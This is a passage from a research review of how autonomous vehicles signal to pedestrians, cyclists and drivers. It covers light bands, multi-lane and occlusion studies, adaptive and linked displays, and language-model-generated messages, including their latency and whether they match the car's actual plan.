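Because each person rated scenes both with and without the band, the leftover part excludes general differences between people, such as some being more trusting than others. So a value of 0.55 does not mean that the band explains 55% of all the variation in the ratings. The rank-biserial correlation shows how far the two sets of ratings separate, from 0 for complete overlap to 1 for no overlap. The effects range from moderate to large on this measure. The band also improved scores on a standard usability questionnaire, with a partial eta squared of 0.49.

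The effect on behaviour was smaller and differed between roles. Drivers entered the junction after 13.8 seconds with the band and 15.1 without it (partial eta squared 0.17). Cyclists took longer with the band, 20.2 seconds against 18.8 (partial eta squared 0.11). The band made no significant difference to when pedestrians stepped into the street, but a cyclist crossing their path delayed them. They then waited 18.1 seconds, compared with 14.4 when nobody else was nearby.

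Colley and colleagues conclude that one design can serve all three groups. The ratings support this, because the band's benefit did not differ significantly between roles except on the usability questionnaire, where it depended on the combination of role and distraction. The times are less clear, because the cyclists' extra 1.4 seconds may come from slowing down to watch the light or from the simulator, whose bicycle brakes participants criticised as too slow. Cyclists also felt less safe than the other two groups and trusted the cars less than pedestrians did.

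Several features of the experiment favoured the band. As in Tian and colleagues' videos, the automated car always yielded, so the experiment could not show what people do when a car with a band keeps driving. Before each scene with a band, participants read that it would blink "as soon as the vehicle intends to let you cross", although the paper describes the signal as unexplained. The results thus show how the band works for people who know its meaning. All participants were between 21 and 30, and most were students.

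Even so, some participants complained that the light came too late. Colley and colleagues found that a band merely confirms what people can already see if it starts blinking only when the car has stopped. They recommend starting a signal when the car is three to five seconds away, or 25 to 42 metres at 30 km/h. The planner would then have to commit to the stop by that point.

### The same light on a car and a bus

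Some of a city's autonomous vehicles will be buses, which may look more threatening than cars whatever lights they carry. *Matching vs. Mismatching Signals of External Human-Machine Interface and Vehicle Kinematics* (Lau, Wilbrink and Oehl, 2024) tested small and large vehicles in a virtual street shared by pedestrians and vehicles. Each vehicle had a pulsing light band, a steady light band or no light. Participants pressed a button on a hand controller to show when they would cross.

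When the vehicles yielded, people decided to cross significantly earlier with the pulsing band than with a steady one or none, for both vehicle sizes. The pulsing band also raised their trust and made them feel safer. Even with the light, the larger vehicle made them more tense than the smaller one.

According to DLR's *Safe interaction between pedestrians and automated vehicles* (2025), a steady light increased people's confidence in the bus but reduced their confidence in the car, compared with no light. A steady light shows only that the vehicle is driving itself, which does not help a pedestrian decide whether to cross. People may also expect it to start pulsing and become uneasy when it doesn't. Lau and colleagues suggest this explanation for a similar result on their test track, where people rated the car's behaviour as less safe with a steady light than with none.

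The DLR team also tested cases in which the light didn't match the vehicle's movement. People tended to rely on the movement, and they rated the experience badly when the light signalled a stop but the vehicle drove on.

### Why results differ between the headset and the road

Two experiments with real cars on test tracks reached different conclusions about pulsing bands. In Lau and colleagues' study, 43 people crossed in front of a van with blacked-out windows that approached at 30 km/h and stopped 7.5 metres away. They started to cross 1.5 seconds after the van began braking when the band pulsed, 2.5 seconds when there was no light and 2.7 seconds when the light was steady. In Horn and colleagues' study, about twenty employees of a car-industry research centre were asked to raise an arm when they felt safe to cross in front of the Jeep. The light made no significant difference to that decision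 or to when they noticed the car slowing down.

Three differences between the studies could explain this. The Jeep drove at no more than 13 km/h, so participants may have been able to judge its movement without a light. Raising an arm is also a different task from walking into the road. Perhaps most important, Lau and colleagues demonstrated the lights and ran practice trials, while Horn and colleagues deliberately left the meaning unexplained. Together with the BMW result, this suggests that a lack of training can hide a benefit both in a simulator and with a real car.

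Lau and colleagues' timings also show how strongly trained participants can rely on the light. In half of the trials with a pulsing band, the van began to brake at 27.5 metres, just as the pulsing started. In the other half, it kept its speed for another 0.9 seconds, until it was 20 metres away, and then braked harder. In both cases, people set off about 2.0 seconds after the pulsing started, so their timing hardly changed with the braking. In the trials with later braking, seven people set off before the van had begun to slow down. The task encouraged this, because participants were told to cross as soon as they recognised that the vehicle was going to yield, and the band never pulsed when the van drove on.

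Virtual reality tends to give favourable results partly because of training and partly because a designer can make a virtual light band clearly visible in every trial, whereas sunlight and reflections can make a real one harder to see. Horn and colleagues fitted the Jeep's bonnet with a dark cover, which an ordinary car would not have, to reduce reflections and improve the contrast. They argue that simulators do not adequately reproduce changes in natural light, and Lau and colleagues suggest that this difference may explain some of the conflicting findings.

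A headset also changes what people pay attention to. The virtual street often contains one important vehicle with one new feature, the light band, and the questionnaire that follows makes it obvious what the researchers are interested in. On a real street, the band is one light among many. A headset's limited sharpness probably also makes gentle braking harder to see, so the light would help participants more than it would help pedestrians on a real street.

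Safety limits what studies with real cars can measure. *Comparison of Methods to Evaluate the Influence of an Automated Vehicle's Driving* describes an experiment that used a hidden-driver car, virtual reality and video. Some participants in virtual reality could walk across the road, but nobody could do so in front of the real car. A study with a real car may therefore record what people say they would do, while one in virtual reality can record them walking. Ratings and behaviour can also differ within the same experiment. In a real-car study by Faas and colleagues, described by Lau and colleagues, a light band made people feel safer but did not significantly change when they started to cross.

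The effect of the method is easier to see within a single research programme. *Interaction between Pedestrians and Highly Automated Vehicles* (Lau, 2025) combines two online studies, a virtual-reality study and the test-track experiment, all with light bands. Online, people felt safe even when the light falsely announced that the vehicle would yield. In virtual reality, people faced with conflicting signals tended to rely on the vehicle's movement. This shift away from relying on the light did not simply continue on the still more realistic test track, where seven people set off because of the light alone. However, the track experiment included no false signals, so it cannot show how many people would have noticed one in time.

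The most recent field results concern vehicle movement. In July and August 2026, researchers from Chemnitz University of Technology and Technische Universität Berlin had pedestrians meet an automated shuttle on a campus in Chemnitz. idw's *How Should Automated Vehicles Interact with Pedestrians?* (2026) reports the first findings but gives no figures. In one study, people's experience of the encounter did not differ significantly whether the shuttle appeared to be driving itself, to have a human driver or to be under remote control, but higher speeds made them feel slightly less safe. In another, how the shuttle braked and where it stopped both had a substantial effect.

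These studies did not report on light signals. But if people feel much the same about a vehicle whether a person or a computer is driving it, as the first result suggests, a steady light that shows only that the vehicle is automated gives them little useful information. This fits the DLR results, in which people decided earlier with the pulsing band but not with the steady one.

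## What fixed signals cannot express in busy scenes

Most experiments with light bands ask one person to judge one vehicle. At a busy junction, several people see the same light.

### One right turn, 27 combinations

Suppose an autonomous car slows to turn right into a side street, in a country that drives on the right. A pedestrian is waiting to cross the mouth of the side street, a cyclist riding alongside the car will continue straight ahead, and an oncoming driver is waiting to turn left into the same street. Each needs one of three answers: "go", "wait" or "not concerned" (the car's plan does not affect them). That makes 3³ = 27 combinations.

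A light that shows only whether the car is yielding has two states. If the pedestrian, the cyclist and the oncoming driver each read it as a signal to them, it can only mean "go" for all three or "wait" for all three. Showing "go" to all three is dangerous, because the driver would turn across the paths of the pedestrian and the cyclist. Five of the 27 combinations contain this kind of conflict, so the other 22 would be safe to show.

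The count overstates the problem somewhat, because people don't rely on the light alone. The oncoming driver knows that left-turning traffic normally has to give way, and someone who is not concerned usually needs no signal. But people still have to work out a good deal for themselves. If the car stops and its light band pulses, the band leaves four gaps:

- Addressee: the oncoming driver sees the same pulsing as the pedestrian and may take it as an offer to turn first.
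- Reason: the car may have stopped for the pedestrian or for the cyclist, and if it was for the cyclist, it may set off as soon as the bicycle has passed.
- Condition: the car's stop makes it safe to cross only if the oncoming driver waits too.
- Timing: the pedestrian does not know how long the car will wait, and the band may start pulsing before she looks at it or after she has made up her mind.

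### A "Walk" sign in the wrong lane

The missing condition matters most on roads with several lanes, where a car in one lane may stop while a car in another drives on. Ye, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Are eHMIs always helpful?*, had 45 people aged 20 to 28 cross two lanes of a virtual road without traffic lights. Autonomous cars drove in both lanes at 14.4 km/h, four seconds apart. In every trial, the cars in only one lane yielded. The cars in each lane showed either nothing, a status message ("Braking" or "Driving") or an instruction ("Walk" or "Stop"). An eye tracker in the headset recorded where people looked.

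Displays in a single lane made people decide faster. They waited 11.7 seconds before crossing when no car had a display, 8.9 seconds when only the near-lane cars showed status messages, and 7.6 seconds when those cars showed instructions. With displays in both lanes, however, the average wait rose to 13.4–15.0 seconds, longer than with no displays.

The researchers then looked for participants who had responded to the wrong car. They counted a participant as misled if that person spent unusually little time looking at the non-yielding cars and unusually little time waiting for them. They set the thresholds using trials in which the yielding cars showed no signal. The percentages below are shares of the 45 participants.

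| Lane that yielded | Display on the cars that did not yield | Misled by a status message from the yielding cars | Misled by an instruction from the yielding cars |
|---|---|---|---|
| Far | None | 11.1% | 53.3% |
| Far | Status message | 6.7% | 8.9% |
| Far | Instruction | 11.1% | 46.7% |
| Near | None | 15.6% | 42.2% |
| Near | Status message | 28.9% | 4.4% |
| Near | Instruction | 31.1% | 4.4% |

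The difference was clearest when only the yielding cars had displays. "Walk" on a car in the far lane misled 24 people, while "Braking" misled five, plausibly because "Walk" sounds like advice about the whole road and "Braking" describes only the car showing it.

However, when the near-lane cars yielded and the far-lane cars also had displays, status messages misled far more people than instructions did. Ye and colleagues suggest that people depend less on a signal from another lane if the car in front of them has its own, and that instructions are easier to understand. But these explanations do not account for the 46.7% who were misled when the near-lane cars showed "Stop" and the far-lane cars showed "Walk". The safest conclusion is that an instruction is risky beside vehicles without displays, a situation pedestrians will face for as long as autonomous vehicles share the road with ordinary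 cars.

A short look and a short wait do not prove that a pedestrian was in danger, since a confident person may also cross quickly. The researchers therefore measured the time between a pedestrian leaving the near lane and the next car reaching the same spot. This gap averaged 2.6 seconds without displays and between 1.2 and 2.0 seconds across the eight display combinations. The researchers classed a gap under 1.5 seconds as a serious conflict, and people misled by far-lane signals were more likely to have one in the near lane. Participants nevertheless rated instructions as more useful and satisfying than status messages.

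### A car hidden behind a truck

In the multi-lane experiment, people could see the car that was not going to stop. *Occlusion-induced risk and interventions in pedestrian-autonomous truck interactions on multi-lane roads* (Ye, Che and colleagues, 2026), which involved three of the same researchers, studied crossings where a large vehicle blocked the view. In the study, 54 people crossed a virtual one-way road with two lanes. Two autonomous trucks, 4.1 metres high, stopped in the near lane, and in comparison trials two autonomous cars stopped there instead. Another car approached in the far lane at 50 km/h and either stopped or drove on. A display on its roof and side read "Vehicle yielding" or "Vehicle non-yielding", but such a display is little use to a pedestrian when a truck blocks the view.

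The study measured safety in the far lane by the pedestrian's time advantage over the approaching car:

time advantage = *d*ᵥ / *v*ᵥ − *d*ₚ / *v*ₚ

Here *d* is the distance to the place where the two paths cross and *v* is the speed, for the vehicle (v) and the pedestrian (p). A car 20 metres away at 50 km/h needs 1.44 seconds to get there. A pedestrian one metre away, walking at 1.25 metres per second, needs 0.8 seconds, which gives an advantage of 0.64 seconds. The researchers took the smallest value while both were within 2.5 seconds of that place.

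The trucks reduced this advantage by 1.494 seconds compared with the cars. Pedestrians reached the far lane about one second later when trucks stood in the near lane, and this delay accounted for 0.405 seconds of the reduction. The researchers attribute the other 1.089 seconds, or 72.9%, to the blocked view. Their statistical model had already allowed for the delay, the weather and differences between people, but the remainder could still include other effects of the trucks. With trucks present, participants rated the near lane about three points riskier on a ten-point scale and the far lane about one point riskier, but their caution did not make up for the blocked view.

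Ye and colleagues then tried three fixed warnings in the most dangerous version of the scene, with trucks, rain and a far-lane car that did not stop:

| Warning | Effect on behaviour | Effect on safety margins |
|---|---|---|
| "Caution blind spot" on the side of the truck | People waited 1.2 seconds longer and looked at the near-lane vehicle 0.6 seconds longer | No significant change |
| "Caution blind spot" projected onto the road ahead of the far-lane car | People looked at the near-lane vehicle about one second less and crossed the far lane 0.2 seconds more slowly | Better in both lanes |
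| Three-second alarm through the headset | No significant change | No significant change |

All three warnings made people rate the crossing as riskier, but only the projection made it measurably safer. It increased the time advantage in the far lane by 0.255 seconds, about a sixth of the average loss the trucks had caused. The sign on the truck and the projection on the road used the same wording, so their positions probably explain the difference. The sign drew people's eyes to a vehicle that had already stopped, while the projection marked where the next one would arrive.

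The projection shows pedestrians that the truck's stop does not make the next lane safe, which the truck's own signal does not show. But the hidden car has to cast the projection, and an ordinary car will not. A car that can detect that a truck is hiding it from a pedestrian could also slow down, which would protect people who overlook the projection or cannot read it.

### The same icon on a different street

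Pedestrians can also understand a clearly visible signal differently depending on the scene around it. Eisele and Petzoldt studied this in 2022 with icons on autonomous vehicles. In *External Human-Machine Interface based on Intent Recognition*, Sun, Shi and colleagues (2025) describe that study as a survey that used pictures of zebra crossings and traffic lights, with vehicles that yielded or did not. In the doctoral thesis *Effects of Novel eHMIs on Pedestrian-Vehicle Interactions*, Eisele (2025) concludes that the surrounding situation significantly affects how pedestrians understand such a message.

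For example, a walking figure on the front of a car at a zebra crossing confirms what the pedestrian already expects, because the car has to give way there anyway. If the pedestrian light is red, the same figure contradicts it, and she may think the icon is meant for someone else or that she can ignore the light. In the turning scene, the cyclist may disregard the figure because it shows a pedestrian. The surroundings fill some of the four gaps at the zebra crossing but create new ones at the traffic light. A designer who tests an icon by itself will therefore learn little about how people will read it at a junction.

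Eisele also found that exposure to external interfaces can change how people behave towards conventional cars, depending on how common the interfaces are. In mixed traffic, someone used to pulsing lights may see no light on a conventional car and conclude that it isn't going to stop, when the car was never fitted with one.

### Reactive and adaptive signalling

Designers who want to keep fixed signals can argue that a car needs better rules for when, where and to whom it shows them, not more signals. *Towards Adaptive External Communication in Autonomous Vehicles* (Tran, Hoggenmueller and colleagues, 2025) provides a framework for such rules. A reactive interface gives the same response whenever it detects a certain state, such as "You can cross" for anyone who seems to want to cross. An adaptive interface also takes other factors into account, so it might show "Take your time, you can cross"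 to a person who has difficulty walking.

The framework divides an adaptive interface into three layers. The input layer covers what the system detects about people and their surroundings, such as a raised hand or fog. The processing layer determines whether to change the signal, what to change and for whom. The output layer consists of the signals and the vehicle's movement, which designers have to coordinate so that they don't conflict. Both example messages could be fixed signals from a list written in advance.

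Tran and colleagues offer the framework as a tool for thinking about designs, and they checked it in a one-hour discussion with seven experts. They present no evidence that adaptive signals work better. One expert pointed out that the framework assumes ideal detection, and a system that mistakes a pause to check a phone for hesitation will adapt in the wrong way. Adapting to a person's age or disability also means inferring these from sensor data, which raises privacy and stereotyping problems.

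### Choosing the moment from the pedestrian's intention

Sun and colleagues built and tested an adaptive interface that mainly addresses timing. It shows "WALK" or "DON'T WALK" only when the pedestrian and the car seem to have conflicting intentions, with both holding back or both about to go.

To recognise an intention, the software first works out how the pedestrian would have to change her speed to reach the meeting point of their paths at the same time as the car:

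*a* = 2(*d* − *vT*) / *T*²

*T* is the time the car needs to reach that point, *d* is the pedestrian's distance from it, and *v* is her speed. Suppose the car is 20 metres away at 7 m/s, so *T* is 2.86 seconds, and the pedestrian is four metres away and walking at 1.2 m/s. Then *a* is about 0.14 m/s². She would have to speed up only slightly to arrive at the same time as the car, so it is unclear who will go first. If *a* is large and positive, she will probably let the car pass, and if it is large and negative, she will probably cross first.

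The software makes the same calculation from the pedestrian's side. Two classifiers, trained on 275 encounters that drones had filmed at German junctions, then predict who will go first. They were right about 95% and 96% of the time on this material. The software converts each prediction into a number between 0 and 1, *s*ₚ for the pedestrian and *s*ᵥ for the vehicle, where a value near 1 means that this party is about to go first. It combines them into a cooperation score:

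score = *s*ᵥ(1 − *s*ₚ) + *s*ₚ(1 − *s*ᵥ)

The display comes on when the score is below 0.9. If the pedestrian's likelihood of going is 0.95 and the car's is 0.05, the score is 0.905 and the display stays off because they already agree on who goes. If both likelihoods are 0.2, both are holding back, so the score is 0.32 and the display comes on.

In a virtual-reality experiment, 32 people met a car that yielded and a car that did not. Each car had no display, a fixed-distance display that came on at 25 metres, or the intention-based display. When the car yielded, the encounter lasted 10.06 seconds without a display, 8.77 seconds with the fixed-distance display and 7.63 seconds with the intention-based one. People also looked at the car for less time with the intention-based display, an average of 4.18 seconds compared with 5.04 with the fixed-distance display.

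The intention-based display came on in every trial in which the car yielded, so its advantage there came from its timing. In one example from Sun and colleagues, the fixed-distance display lit up before the participant had looked at the car. When the car did not yield, the intention-based display came on in only 17 of 32 trials, and participants reported paying more attention to the rest of the traffic than they did with the fixed-distance display (7.17 against 5.97 on a ten-point scale). This attention mattered because an ordinary car was approaching in the other lane. However, the instructions told everyone to cross as quickly as possible, which favours any design that saves time.

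The method narrows the timing gap by showing the message when the pedestrian needs it, but "WALK" still does not indicate how long the car will wait, whom the message is for, the reason for it or any condition attached to it. In the turning scene, the software would have to compare the car's intention with those of three people, and might find that the pedestrian needs "WALK" just when the oncoming driver needs the opposite message.

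### Linking the signals of several vehicles

Each car signals only for itself, so its signal does not show pedestrians whether the next lane is safe. Tran, Parker and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring the Impact of Interconnected External Interfaces in Autonomous Vehicles*, tested signals that also depend on traffic in that lane. When an autonomous car stopped for the pedestrian, it projected a zebra crossing onto the road. With unlinked signals the crossing was always green, but with linked signals it stayed red until both lanes were safe. Only one car projected a crossing, to avoid clutter, and a Wi-Fi symbol showed that the cars were connected.

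In virtual reality, 32 people each crossed a two-lane street nine times, three times each with linked signals, unlinked signals and no signals. The near-lane car always stopped. In the far lane, an autonomous car yielded, a human-driven car yielded or no car yielded. Half the participants had received an explanation of linked signals beforehand.

People felt safer with either kind of signal than with none, but they did not have fewer collisions. They had seven in trials without signals, ten with unlinked signals and twelve with linked ones, all in the far lane. The differences were not statistically significant. The totals also can't be used to predict collisions on a real street, because the virtual cars had no emergency braking and participants blamed 13 of the 29 collisions on misjudging distance or time, partly because of the headset. But in ten cases, they had assumed that the cars would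 stop or at least slow down for them. Three collisions happened because participants thought the unlinked green crossing covered the whole street. One of them knew about linked signals and thought the unlinked cars were connected too.

The red crossing expressed the condition poorly because it combined red, which means stop, with a zebra pattern, which means people can cross. One participant refused to cross even half of the road, and another walked on as usual because it looked like a zebra crossing. Six of the twelve collisions with linked signals happened in scenes where the crossing stayed red throughout. As with light bands, the signal worked better for people who had learned what it meant. Ten of the 16 people who had received the explanation understood the red as a reminder to be careful.

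Linked signals can close the condition gap in principle, because the car withholds the green crossing until the other lane is safe. But this requires the car to know what every relevant vehicle will do. In the turning scene, an oncoming autonomous car could confirm by radio that it will wait. A human driver sends no message, so the car would have to judge from the driver's movement whether the driver will wait.

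A more cautious option is to leave out the instruction to cross when the car has less information about the surrounding traffic. Tran and colleagues describe an earlier study by Colley and others in which people with visual impairments evaluated spoken messages. The participants preferred "I'm stopping, you can cross", a phrase intended for vehicles that exchange data with the traffic around them. When a human-driven car was present, the message became just "I'm stopping", a status the car can guarantee by itself. The results from the multi-lane road support using the shorter message when a car yields next to vehicles without displays.

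### Aiming a signal at one person

A simpler remedy for the addressee gap would be to show each person a separate signal. Three fixed signals would then be enough for all 27 combinations in the turning scene. The car could, for example, show "go" to the pedestrian, "wait" to the oncoming driver and nothing to the cyclist. The number of combinations is therefore a reason to direct signals at individual people, but not in itself a reason to give the car a larger vocabulary.

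Tran and colleagues discuss ÆVITA, an early prototype from a 2012 dissertation at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. It tracks people's bodies and uses directional sound to speak to them one at a time. One person hears "It is safe for you to walk", and the next hears "It is also safe for you to walk". This tells each person that the message is for them, if the street is quiet enough and they understand the language, but it does not convey the condition. Directional sound is also less precise when people stand close together, and an oncoming driver with the windows closed may not hear it.

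A projection directs a signal at a place. It can show who the signal is for if only one person is standing there, and its edges can suggest where the car's assurance ends. Five participants in Tran and colleagues' experiment noticed that the green crossing covered only half of the street and worked out that it applied only to the near lane. Three others thought it covered the whole street and collided with a car, so the edge of a projection is not a reliable cue.

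None of these methods gives the reason for a stop. When the cars had no signals, 11 of the 32 participants said they could not tell whether a car had stopped for them or for some other reason, such as a technical fault. A designer could add fixed phrases for common reasons, such as "Waiting for cyclist", but covering every combination of four possible addressees, six reasons and three waiting times would take 4 × 6 × 3 = 72 phrases. Joining recorded parts, as station announcements do, would require only 13 recordings, but they would still have to be chosen in advance. A language model could give the reason without a prepared list, provided it had correct information about why the car stopped.

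## Turning a driving decision into a sentence

The Tongji system by Dong and colleagues links a language model directly to the driving software of cars that meet at an intersection without traffic lights. The system describes the positions and speeds of nearby vehicles in text, uses the model to help choose a manoeuvre, and then has the model put that manoeuvre into words.

### From positions and speeds to a description

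The system first selects the vehicles that matter. It includes any vehicle that is close by along the lane. It also includes a vehicle further away if the two paths cross and both vehicles would reach the crossing point at nearly the same time. To check this, it calculates

arrival-time difference = |*d*₁/*v*₁ − *d*₂/*v*₂|

where *d* is each vehicle's distance to the crossing point and *v* is its speed. Suppose the autonomous car is 24 metres from that point and travelling at 8 m/s, and an oncoming car is 21 metres from it and travelling at 6 m/s. They would arrive after 3.0 and 3.5 seconds. The difference is half a second, so one of them has to give way. If the oncoming car were 48 metres away, it would arrive after 8 seconds, and the autonomous car could turn first.

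The formula works badly at very low speeds. For a car creeping at 0.2 m/s, three metres from the crossing point, it gives an arrival time of 15 seconds, although the driver could accelerate at any moment. Dong and colleagues therefore treat the estimate with caution when a vehicle is almost stationary. The formula gives no arrival time for a pedestrian waiting at the kerb, because her speed is zero, so a version for pedestrians would have to estimate when she might start walking.

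The software then sorts the scene into objects (the road users), processes (what each of them is doing, such as slowing down or turning) and relations (possible collisions and who has priority). It tells the language model, for example, that an oncoming car is turning left slowly and that its path conflicts with the autonomous vehicle's, rather than giving it a list of coordinates. When Dong and colleagues changed only the input format, the model's decisions were 12.2 percentage points more accurate with this description than with raw data.

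### From scores to a sentence

The system gives each of its five possible manoeuvres a value *V*, a weighted sum that reflects how well the manoeuvre fits the lane and route, how safe it is and how quickly it gets the car through. A standard formula from research on human choices converts these values into probabilities:

*P*ᵢ = exp(*V*ᵢ) / [exp(*V*₁) + … + exp(*V*₅)]

In the worked example, slowing down scored 1.5 times as high as accelerating (0.48 against 0.32), so their *V* values differ by ln 1.5, or about 0.41. The penalty on changing manoeuvres can outweigh a difference this small. If the car had been accelerating and the penalty were 0.5, accelerating would lead slowing down by 44% to 40%. A larger penalty makes the plan and any message about it steadier, but it also makes the car react later to real changes in the scene.

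The language model then reviews the result. Its prompt includes an instruction to act as an experienced driver, the scene, the five probabilities and anything the people involved have said. In the example, the passenger has just said they are in a hurry. The model recommends a manoeuvre, gives its reason and names any options to rule out, so it can override the highest-scoring option. It also infers what other drivers intend, but the system excludes an inference from the main decision if the model's confidence in it is below 0.7.

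Once the manoeuvre is chosen, the software randomly generates many possible end positions and speeds, calculates a path to each, and picks the one that best combines short travel time with smooth acceleration.

The message comes from a separate request to the language model. In "I am slowing down; please go ahead", the first half restates the driving decision, but the second half adds an invitation that the decision does not contain, because a car can slow down without giving way. To justify the invitation, the software would also have to give the model the car's planned path, which shows whether the car will stay clear of the crossing point until the other driver has gone through.

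### What the simulator tests measured

Dong and colleagues tested the system in a driving simulator, where a person drove straight through an intersection while the autonomous car turned left across their path. Each car started 40 metres from the centre of the intersection, at 6, 8 or 10 m/s. The same person drove against three systems: a car-following model that reacts to the distance between vehicles, a game-theoretic model that accounts for the other driver's likely responses to its moves, and the language-model system. The researchers repeated each test 30 times.

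They measured how long, on average, a conflict between the two cars' paths lasted. At the medium and high speeds, this conflict time was about 35% shorter with the language-model system than with the car-following model, and about 10% shorter than with the game-theoretic one. The language-model car also had the highest average speed throughout, though its ride was slightly less smooth than the game-theoretic car's. In one example at 6 m/s, the car-following car braked and the two cars became stuck, while the game-theoretic car accelerated and forced the other driver to brake hard. The language-model car told the driver what it would do, and both got through without much delay.

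Dong and colleagues interpret a short conflict time as a sign of safety, but a car that pushes its way through also ends a conflict quickly. Nor does the experiment show how much the message contributed. The three systems drove differently, and Dong and colleagues describe messages only for the language-model car, so better driving alone could explain its whole advantage. To isolate the message's effect, researchers would have to test the same driving with and without it.

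Only one person drove the other car, so that driver's habits affect every comparison, and over many trials the driver could have learned how each system behaved. No pedestrians took part, and a pedestrian has no car body for protection, may not be able to read a display at that distance, and can change her mind within a step.

In a second test, 22 volunteers used two linked simulators separated by a curtain. One volunteer drove straight ahead while either another volunteer or the language-model system controlled a car turning left. The first driver then judged whether a person had been driving the other car. These judgements were right 57% of the time, which Dong and colleagues say is not meaningfully different from guessing. But with only 44 judgements, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere between about 42% and 72%, so people may still be able to tell the two apart fairly often. Volunteers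 rated the model's driving almost as natural as a person's, at 3.9 against 4.1 out of 5. These ratings cover how the car drove and don't show whether anyone would understand its messages.

### How far the car travels before the message appears

The structured description also cut the average delay before a decision from 6.59 to 3.88 seconds. At 30 km/h, a car travels 55 metres in 6.59 seconds and 32 metres in 3.88. Even with the shorter delay, if the car in the opening example were 30 metres from the pedestrian, it would pass her before it had decided whether to stop. Dong and colleagues describe the system as a proof of concept and acknowledge that the delay is still high for real-time driving. The request that then produces the message adds more delay.

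A faster planner could make the decision and leave only the wording to the language model. But if the car starts braking 30 metres from the pedestrian and the message appears 3.88 seconds later, the car is by then 6.4 metres away and has slowed to 14 km/h, so the message mostly confirms what she can already see.

Current on-board models can be much faster than this, depending on the hardware and the task. *ParkSense* (2026) cites speeds of 15 to 25 tokens (words or parts of words) per second for text models with seven billion parameters on Nvidia's Jetson AGX Orin, a computer for vehicles and robots. "I am slowing down; please go ahead" is about ten tokens, so it would take roughly half a second at 20 tokens per second. Nvidia's *Performance Benchmarks* lists at least 144 tokens per second for a model with two billion parameters. At that speed, the sentence would take less than a tenth of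 a second.

The model also needs time to process its input. In *LMMR* (2026), a small model on a Jetson Orin took 465 milliseconds to process its prompt and 367 milliseconds to generate a short answer. According to *ParkSense*, an image adds two to four seconds before the first word. *Seeing at the Edge* (2026) measured more than five seconds for a complete answer about an image on a smaller Orin computer.

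Reasoning in words also takes time. If the model writes 100 tokens of reasoning before the message, it needs another five seconds at 20 tokens per second, or 0.7 seconds at 144. *Interact, Instruct to Improve* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025), which describes an earlier Tongji system, reports between 1.8 and 10.2 seconds per reasoning step for four language models. The slowest was DeepSeek-R1, which is designed to reason at length.

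Nvidia's Alpamayo produces a short explanation and a driving path from camera images, and its speed depends heavily on the hardware. *Alpamayo-R1* (2025) reports a latency of 99 milliseconds on a powerful workstation graphics card. *Latency Analysis and Optimization of Alpamayo 1 via Efficient Trajectory Generation* (2026) found that generating one path took about four seconds on a DGX Spark, a compact desktop computer.

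| Task and hardware | Delay | Distance covered at 30 km/h |
|---|---|---|
| Decision from raw data (Dong and colleagues) | 6.59 s | 55 m |
| Decision from a structured description (Dong and colleagues) | 3.88 s | 32 m |
| One reasoning step with Llama 3 (Fang and colleagues) | 2.6 s | 22 m |
| Answer about an image, Orin Nano Super (*Seeing at the Edge*) | 5.58 s | 46 m |
| Reading a text prompt and answering, Orin (*LMMR*) | 0.83 s | 7 m |
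| Explanation and path, workstation card (*Alpamayo-R1*) | 0.10 s | 0.8 m |

These tasks differ too much to rank the models. But the results suggest that a short sentence based on a short text description could appear within about a second, while a message that requires a new analysis of the scene or long reasoning would often come too late for someone about to cross.

### Composing, preparing or choosing a message

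In Fang and colleagues' system, the car can act without waiting for a message because two processes run side by side. One searches a stored collection of simulated encounters for the past situation most similar to the present one and retrieves a driving action from it. In the other, the language model estimates whether the other driver is aggressive, conservative or neither, and writes the message. The message can still arrive after the situation it describes has changed.

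The model could also write messages in advance, one for each manoeuvre the planner is considering, while the car is still far from the crossing. Five messages of ten tokens each would take about 2.5 seconds at 20 tokens per second. Once the planner commits to a manoeuvre, the software can immediately show the matching message. However, a prepared message can go out of date. "Waiting for the cyclist" is wrong if the cyclist has already passed, so the software has to discard messages when the scene changes.

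Templates require even less computation while the car is driving. Designers write sentences with a gap, such as "Stopping for the …", and the software fills the gap from a list of things the car can recognise. Five sentences and six possible insertions give 30 messages, few enough for people to check and translate in advance. Either a language model or a simple rule can choose the template. As with fixed phrases, the car cannot give a reason that the designers did not include.

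For a car approaching a crossing, templates seem the better choice, because the useful messages are short and predictable and must appear quickly. Free composition is more useful when the vehicles have stopped. In a stand-off like the one between the three robotaxis in Austin, a two-second wait would hardly matter, and a driver stuck behind them might want an explanation that designers hadn't foreseen.

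There appears to be no published experiment that directly compares generated messages with fixed ones for real road users, so this recommendation is based on delays and on what each method can express. Xia, Gui and colleagues (2025) note in *Automating eHMI Action Design with LLMs for Automated Vehicle Communication* that most studies of external interfaces use predefined text. They use language models to design light and gesture sequences for messages that already exist. Sun and colleagues varied when a display came on but kept its words the same.

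A direct test would change only the wording of the message and keep its timing and the car's movement constant. It would have to include stops made for unusual reasons, because a composed sentence can hardly improve on "Stopping" at an ordinary crossing.

### Messages from the plan and accounts written afterwards

A composed message also has to be true, and whether it is depends on where the model gets its information. One method gives the model the planned manoeuvre and the recorded reason for it, so the model only chooses the words. Another gives the model a picture of the scene, tells it that the car is slowing down, and asks it to explain why.

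Suppose the car brakes for a parked van while a pedestrian stands at the kerb beside it. The car's plan includes the van as the reason for braking, but a model given only the camera image may well write "Stopping for pedestrian". That message fits the car's movement so far, but the car does not plan to stop for her, and it may steer around the van and drive on just as she steps out.

A message can differ from the plan even when the same system produces both. In the field tests by Fang and colleagues, the system retrieved the action from the stored encounters, while the language model produced the message through its own reasoning. The two processes exchanged information, but the published procedure has no step that checks whether the action matches a message such as "I will be Slower".

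Vision-language-action models generate both text and a driving path from camera images. They usually write out their reasoning before they produce the path, so a developer could shorten that text and show it to pedestrians. This would work only if the text reliably described what the car was about to do.

Manalu, Wazir and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals*, collected scenes in which a model's reasoning announced a movement to the left or right, and checked on which side its planned path ended. AutoVLA's path matched in 187 of 202 scenes from one dataset. Alpamayo-1.5's matched in only 71 of 155 and Alpamayo-R1's in 59 of 121, about as often as expected by chance. The measure is rough, because Alpamayo often describes a slight shift within the lane, and a bend in the road could move the end of the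 path further than the shift does. But the typical end points of Alpamayo-1.5's "left" and "right" paths were only one centimetre apart, compared with about seven metres for AutoVLA.

The researchers also changed the decision in the models' reasoning, for example from "nudge left" to "nudge right", and measured how far the path moved. They subtracted the effect of paraphrasing alone. AutoVLA's path changed more when they deleted the text than when they changed its meaning, so its reasoning has little influence on the path, even though the two usually agree. Alpamayo-1.5 did respond to changes in meaning, but the largest effect was only 19% of the effect of blanking the cameras.

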